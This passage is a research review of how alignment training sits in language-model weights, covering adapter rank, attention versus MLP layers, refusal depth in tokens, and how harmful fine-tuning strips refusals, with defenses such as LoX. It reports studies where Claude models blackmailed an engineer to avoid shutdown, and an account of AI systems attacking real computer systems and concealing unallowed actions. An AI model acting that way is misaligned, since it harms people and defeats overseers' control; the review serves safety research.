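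But much of this evidence is about how the models speak. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in different words. A model could favor an ethical or gentle tone without deciding differently when something is at stake. The same large model wrote the training answers and judged the results, which could bias its judgments toward the trained characters.

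Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, provide better evidence that such adapters affect decisions. They used a modified version of the same process to train adapters that raise or lower each of the five main traits in human personality research. Because an adapter is a change to the weights, they could combine two of them as

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

where each ΔW is one adapter's update and each s sets its strength. A value of 0.5 halves the update, and −1 reverses it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the traits mostly followed these settings. Less agreeable versions complied with more harmful requests. Combining more agreeableness with more conscientiousness reduced compliance with jailbreaks while adding few refusals of harmless requests.

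Baines and colleagues reduced the finished adapters from rank 64 to rank 1, and the traits remained strong. This suggests that one direction per matrix can hold much of a trait, but the researchers left open whether training at rank 1 from the start would work. The adapters were not perfectly selective. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone still changed how often the model apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

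*Side Effects of Character Training* looks for such unintended changes by testing each character-trained model against the other characters' principles as well as its own. It reports that most models took on their intended character.

Character training can carry over poorly to tasks outside ordinary chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* used ten of the characters from Maiya and colleagues and had the models complete tasks with software tools, ending with an email. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat answers but only between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. Some of the drop may be appropriate, since a sarcastic assistant has good reason not to write sarcastic emails on a user's behalf. The classifier was also trained on chat answers, so it may recognize the characters less well in emails. Still, the result is a reason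 not to treat a stable personality in chat as a stable set of values.

### Do attention layers matter more for character?

Two related studies suggest that character traits depend heavily on attention, although neither trained adapters. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) changed the weights of Llama 3.1 directly. Editing the attention output matrices gave the best balance between expressing a trait and remaining coherent. Editing the MLP down matrices changed the trait less and did more damage, and editing both did not consistently help. The study used the same settings for every placement, which may have suited attention better. Edits to the middle layers changed traits most, and edits to the early layers did the most harm to general knowledge.

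*Steering at the Source* (2026) added trait vectors to the inputs and outputs of individual attention and MLP layers. This made the traits much stronger only at particular attention layers, which for most traits were layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each trait's direction in the residual stream also changed sharply at these layers and stayed stable afterward. The study concludes that these attention layers produce the persona.

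These results differ from those on refusal, where the MLPs wrote most of the signal. Character may depend more on attention because a model has to keep using information from earlier in the text about who it is supposed to be. But edits calculated without training, and vectors added while a model runs, don't show where training would work best.

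## Does a small update mean that alignment is shallow?

A small update does not by itself mean that alignment is shallow. "Depth" can refer to at least five properties of alignment training, and the rank of the update is only one of them.

| Sense of depth | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Rank | how many directions the update uses in each weight matrix |
| Layers | where in the network the update acts |
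| Tokens | how far into an answer the model's predictions differ from the base model's |
| Generalization | how far from the training data the new behavior appears |
| Persistence | how much of the behavior survives later training |

Whether training is shallow depends on whether we measure the update's rank, how broadly it changes behavior, or how easily those changes can be removed. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code, a rank-1 adapter caused misbehavior on many subjects, while full fine-tuning on the same data caused almost none. When Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, the effects were also broad, but 40 safe examples removed most of them, partly because the safe answers were longer.

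Depth in layers and depth in tokens are also independent. Every layer runs at every token, so a change to the second layer can affect the two-hundredth word of an answer, and a change to the last layer might affect only the first word.

### The argument for shallowness

Research on refusals supports a serious argument that alignment is shallow. Rank-1 adapters can teach a model to refuse, a few components seem to produce much of this behavior, and safety training mainly changes the start of an answer. On this view, alignment is a small addition to an otherwise unchanged base model. If so, we should expect it to fail in unfamiliar situations and later training to remove it easily.

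The inference from low rank to shallowness is too broad. Rank-1 adapters also matched full fine-tuning in RL on math problems. If rank 1 made refusals shallow, it would make this mathematical reasoning shallow too.

A rank-1 update may be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests because the model can already recognize them. Another model might need a much larger update to learn the same behavior. A low rank therefore shows how little training had to add to this particular model.

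The rank of an update does not measure its size. In the rank-1 example at the start, doubling b doubles the adapter's correction but leaves its rank at 1. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far training on insecure code moved the model's average activations. A rank-1 adapter moved them about 88 units and full fine-tuning moved them 154, so the adapter's shift was more than half as large.

The evidence that refusals depend on a few components is weaker than it looks. The block of MLPs that came first in all of Zong and colleagues' searches restored far fewer refusals on its own than the MLPs of all layers did together. A few components can also have wide effects. In Haseeb and Tahir's models, five attention heads accounted for much of the broad misalignment.

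### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the idea of depth in tokens. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, using 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. At every position in these answers, they measured how differently the two versions predicted the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

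Σ p_aligned(v) × log(p_aligned(v) / p_base(v))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and both models see the request and the answer so far. If the models agree completely, the divergence is zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.1. The divergence is then about 1.76.

For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, each aligned model predicted the rest much as its base model did.

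Suppose a base model starts a certain harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.5. It then gives the whole answer with probability 0.3. If safety training lowers only the probability of starting, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0005. The model now looks very safe, but it still completes the answer half the time if it ever starts.

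Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers for SFT don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

The shortcut works because base models can already continue a refusal. The chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. On this test, making a base model start with similar words had most of the effect of safety training. When its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base version of Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's.

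The decline in divergence isn't specific to safety, however. Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models also differ less and less during an ordinary helpful answer. Any long stretch of text makes the next word easier to predict, so the two models' predictions become more similar. Low divergence late in an answer is therefore weak evidence by itself that safety training didn't affect that part. The models' failure to recover from harmful openings is better evidence.

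### Training a model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training on what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above zero, the refusal interrupts the answer mid-sentence, which makes the text incoherent, so human writers and the model are both unlikely to produce it.

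They used 256 such examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further. To protect its other abilities, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. The retrained model diverged from the base model much more on the later tokens of harmful answers than the original chat model did. When the first 40 tokens of an answer were already harmful, the original chat model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. A judge preferred the original chat model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and this fell only to 49.5% after retraining.

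Training on 256 examples was enough to make refusals much deeper in tokens. The experiment changed the training data, and nothing in its results suggests that the original model lacked the capacity for deeper refusals. But the experiment started from a chat model that Meta had already aligned, so it doesn't show how well the same examples would work in alignment training from the start.

Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA mostly changed the start of each sentence, which is some evidence that an update's rank is linked to how many tokens deep its effects reach. But they used a low learning rate for LoRA, and they studied general instructions rather than refusals.

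### Protecting the opening during later training

Depth in tokens also affects persistence. Fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless task can weaken its refusals, and Qi and colleagues suspected that it does so mainly by changing how answers begin. They tested this with a training objective that resists changes to the first five tokens. For each token in the training data, the objective multiplies the usual training signal by

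w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_aligned)^β)

where p_new is the token's current probability, p_aligned is its probability in the original chat model, and β sets the strength of the protection. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, as in ordinary SFT. Suppose training has made a token ten times as probable as before. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.02 and training almost stops pushing. With β = 0.1, which they used from the sixth token on, w is still 0.89.

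Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint, the share rose to 3.2%, and the summaries scored nearly as well on word overlap (50.1, compared with 51.7 without the constraint). After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the share was 88.9% without the constraint and 4.6% with it. Accuracy on grade-school math was lower with the constraint, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

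The constraint made refusals last longer under later training, which supports the claim that such training damages refusals mainly by changing their opening words. The constraint did not teach the model to recover from a bad start, so refusals can become more persistent without extending deeper into the response.

### Fifty tokens at every position

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tie safety to a small set of tokens rather than to the first few positions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests safely, then compared the probabilities that it and its base model gave to every token in the vocabulary at each position. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average increase over the base model "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "assistant", "but" and a comma.

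To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers raised the scores of all 50 at every step of the base model's answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. When they blocked the 50 tokens, the share rose only to 41.5%. They conclude that safe behavior depends strongly on these tokens. The small effect of blocking them fits this conclusion poorly, and an experiment on a base model can't show what an aligned model relies on. The comma's presence among the 50 is another reason for caution, because the method picks out whatever is more common in Qwen's refusals than the base model predicts, including their style.

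Their training method keeps the relative probabilities of the safety tokens close to those of the aligned model throughout an answer. They compared this method with the constraint on the first five positions. They trained all the models with rank-8 adapters on 4,500 examples of an ordinary task mixed with 500 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary SFT | First five positions protected | Safety tokens protected |
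|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 1.60% | 83.71% | 16.93% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1.60% | 71.25% | 10.92% | 9.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 0.32% | 81.47% | 61.34% | 0.96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, math | 0.00% | 89.46% | 26.52% | 12.14% |

Protecting the first five tokens helped in every case, but in Llama most of the damage remained. Safety in these newer models may therefore depend on more than those tokens, although the constraint might also work better if its strength were tuned for each model. In Qwen, the constraint prevented nearly all learning from the math data, and accuracy stayed at about 56% instead of rising to about 82%.

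The choice of tokens explains only part of the improvement that Wang and colleagues report. On the news task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left 36.7% of answers harmful. Limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens reduced this to 25.9%, and weighting those tokens by importance reduced it to 18.9%. It fell to 6.7% when the aligned model's predictions without the user's prompt were also mixed into the reference probabilities, a change meant to make harmful training examples distort those probabilities less. Protecting as many as 1,600 tokens worked about as well as protecting 50. Fifty tokens can therefore be enough to preserve refusals in this setting, but these results don't show that safety is confined to them.

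In the same experiments, refusals persisted without any protection when the news data contained no harmful examples. Ordinary training with a rank-8 adapter left 1.28% of answers harmful, slightly fewer than before. Whether refusals persist depends on what the model learns next as much as on how it learned to refuse.

### Strengthening the alignment update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect rank to persistence more directly in *LoX*. They aligned Llama-2-7B with DPO on up to 65,600 examples of human preferences, then subtracted the original weights to isolate the alignment update ΔW. They split each matrix's update into its singular directions and tested how many of the strongest they had to add to the base model to recover the aligned model's safety. Adding the top six per matrix brought the rate of harmful answers to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's.

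The test covered only refusals, on 100 harmful requests, so it supports the shallow view less strongly than it appears to. The model also learned to be helpful from the preference data, and six directions may not recover that helpfulness.

Their method, low-rank extrapolation, makes these directions stronger without any further training:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α × (the k strongest directions of ΔW)

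With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six strongest directions have 2.25 times their original strength. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on several datasets, including Dolly, which contains ordinary instructions, and Pure Bad, which contains harmful examples.

| Later training | Harmful answers without extrapolation | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
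| Pure Bad | 63% | 9% |

The model could still learn new tasks, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 36.5% instead of 37.1%.

Extrapolation adds no new directions, so the alignment update keeps the same rank. The refusals nevertheless last much longer, so low rank can't be what made them fragile. How far the update moves the weights could matter instead. Suppose alignment moves the weights by 1 unit along a direction that supports refusals, and later training moves them back by 0.8, leaving 0.2. If extrapolation had first increased the 1 to 2.25, the same training would leave 1.45.

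Perin and colleagues give a similar explanation. They mapped how the rate of harmful answers changes as the weights move away from the aligned model, and found that the aligned model sits in a narrow safe region close to an unsafe one. Extrapolation moves it to a wider safe region, where the same later training does less harm. Using more alignment data also made the refusals last longer, although it's unclear by how much. After training on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers was 33% with the least alignment data and 15% with the most in one set of results, and 47% and 11% in another.

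The method was much less effective in some cases. When Mistral-7B was later trained on Alpaca, the method lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 80% to 77%, or from 69% to 66% with more alignment data. For the Llama model with the least alignment data, it raised the rate from 69.3% to 81.3% after training that gave the model a completely obedient identity. For the Llama model with the most alignment data, the same later training left 42.3% of answers harmful when six directions were strengthened, but only 7.3% when 100 were. Strengthening six directions can therefore be enough to produce refusals without being enough to preserve them through later training.

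### Refusals that return

A model that stops refusing after fine-tuning may still have most of what it needs to refuse. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) trained rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One in twenty training examples was unsafe, and the rest taught the model to follow detailed instructions. After training, the model answered 60.58% of harmful requests, up from 2.69%.

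They then corrected the finished adapter without retraining it. For each matrix, they used the difference between the instruct model and its base version to estimate what alignment had changed. They kept the part of the adapter that lay within the main directions of this difference and shrank the rest, most strongly where the rest was large. Afterward, the model answered 1.73% of the harmful requests. Its score for following instructions was 79.2, compared with 83.0 before the correction and 73.6 before any training. Results on a Gemma model were similar.

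The model kept much of its new skill when the refusals returned, so the unsafe and useful parts of the adapter must have been at least partly separable. The return of the refusals is less informative, because removing a LoRA adapter always restores the original model. The evidence is limited, however, because weakening the whole adapter might have had some of the same effect, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases.

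### Drift toward the base model

One explanation for fragile alignment is that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its base version. Drake and Eberstadt looked for this in their 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They defined an alignment axis as the average activations of the instruct model minus those of the base model. They then measured the cosine similarity between this axis and the drift, which is the change in activations that further fine-tuning caused. A similarity of −1 would mean that a model had moved straight back toward the base.

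They did this for four versions of the instruct model, trained on secure or insecure code with either a rank-32 adapter or full fine-tuning. The cosine was between about −0.75 and −0.80 in every case, so even training on secure code, which contains nothing harmful, moved the model mostly backward.

Only the model whose adapter was trained on insecure code became noticeably misaligned, though. It differed from the others by moving toward the misaligned persona, whose direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment axis. Drifting toward the base model was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment.

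A cosine measures the direction of a change, but not its size. If instruct training had moved a model by 10 units, a later drift of 2 units with a cosine of −0.8 would undo 1.6 units, or 16%, while a drift of 8 units with the same cosine would undo 64%. Full fine-tuning moved the model roughly twice as far as LoRA did, so it undid more of the instruct training even though the cosines were similar.

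The training format could be part of the cause. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the models on plain text without the usual chat markers, which may have made the instruct model process text more like a base model, whatever the text was about. None of their eight questions was a harmful request, so the results give little evidence about whether the models still refused as reliably as before.

### How far alignment training generalizes

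A refusal that survives later training may still fail in situations that safety training didn't cover. The best evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of these models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas they acted on their own with software tools.

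The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This only lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three tests from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to such dilemmas with an instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. These answers included good reasons as well as good actions, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

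A very different dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In its conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this dataset also improved the model more on a broader automated audit than training on the larger one did. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not on separate audits.

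Two models can therefore look equally aligned on a test but differ in how widely that behavior extends. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later RL.

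Some of their results still suggest narrow alignment. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Good behavior seems to have become partly tied to the character of Claude, so it weakened when the model played a different character.

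OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar method. (Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and the final stages.) Documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs did not differ substantially from those trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

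The two teams used different models and documents, and the later training may matter as well. After training on their documents, Kutasov and colleagues used RL aimed at harmless behavior, which could reinforce what the model had learned from the documents, while training in reasoning does not.

In December 2026, Anthropic's researchers still considered it a common problem that alignment training generalizes poorly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such incidents can have causes other than poor generalization, but they show that good results on alignment tests don't guarantee good behavior in use.

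### Did these studies vary rank or placement?

Almost none of this work varied the rank or placement of an adapter while measuring another kind of depth.

| Study | Rank | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | not varied | not varied |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 throughout | not varied |
| Perin and colleagues | varied only after training, by strengthening 6 or more directions | not varied |
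| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | 16 throughout | attention only |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 1 to 64 for misalignment; 32 or full fine-tuning for drift | all linear layers |
| Kutasov and colleagues | not stated | not stated |

No published study seems to have trained the same refusals or values at several ranks, or on attention and MLPs separately, and then tested how well they generalize and how long they last. Drake and Eberstadt come closest. They varied the rank on fixed data and measured how broadly misbehavior spread, but a lower rank might not also make good behavior generalize more widely. Kutasov and colleagues measured the spread of good behavior, but they changed the data rather than the rank and don't say whether they used adapters.
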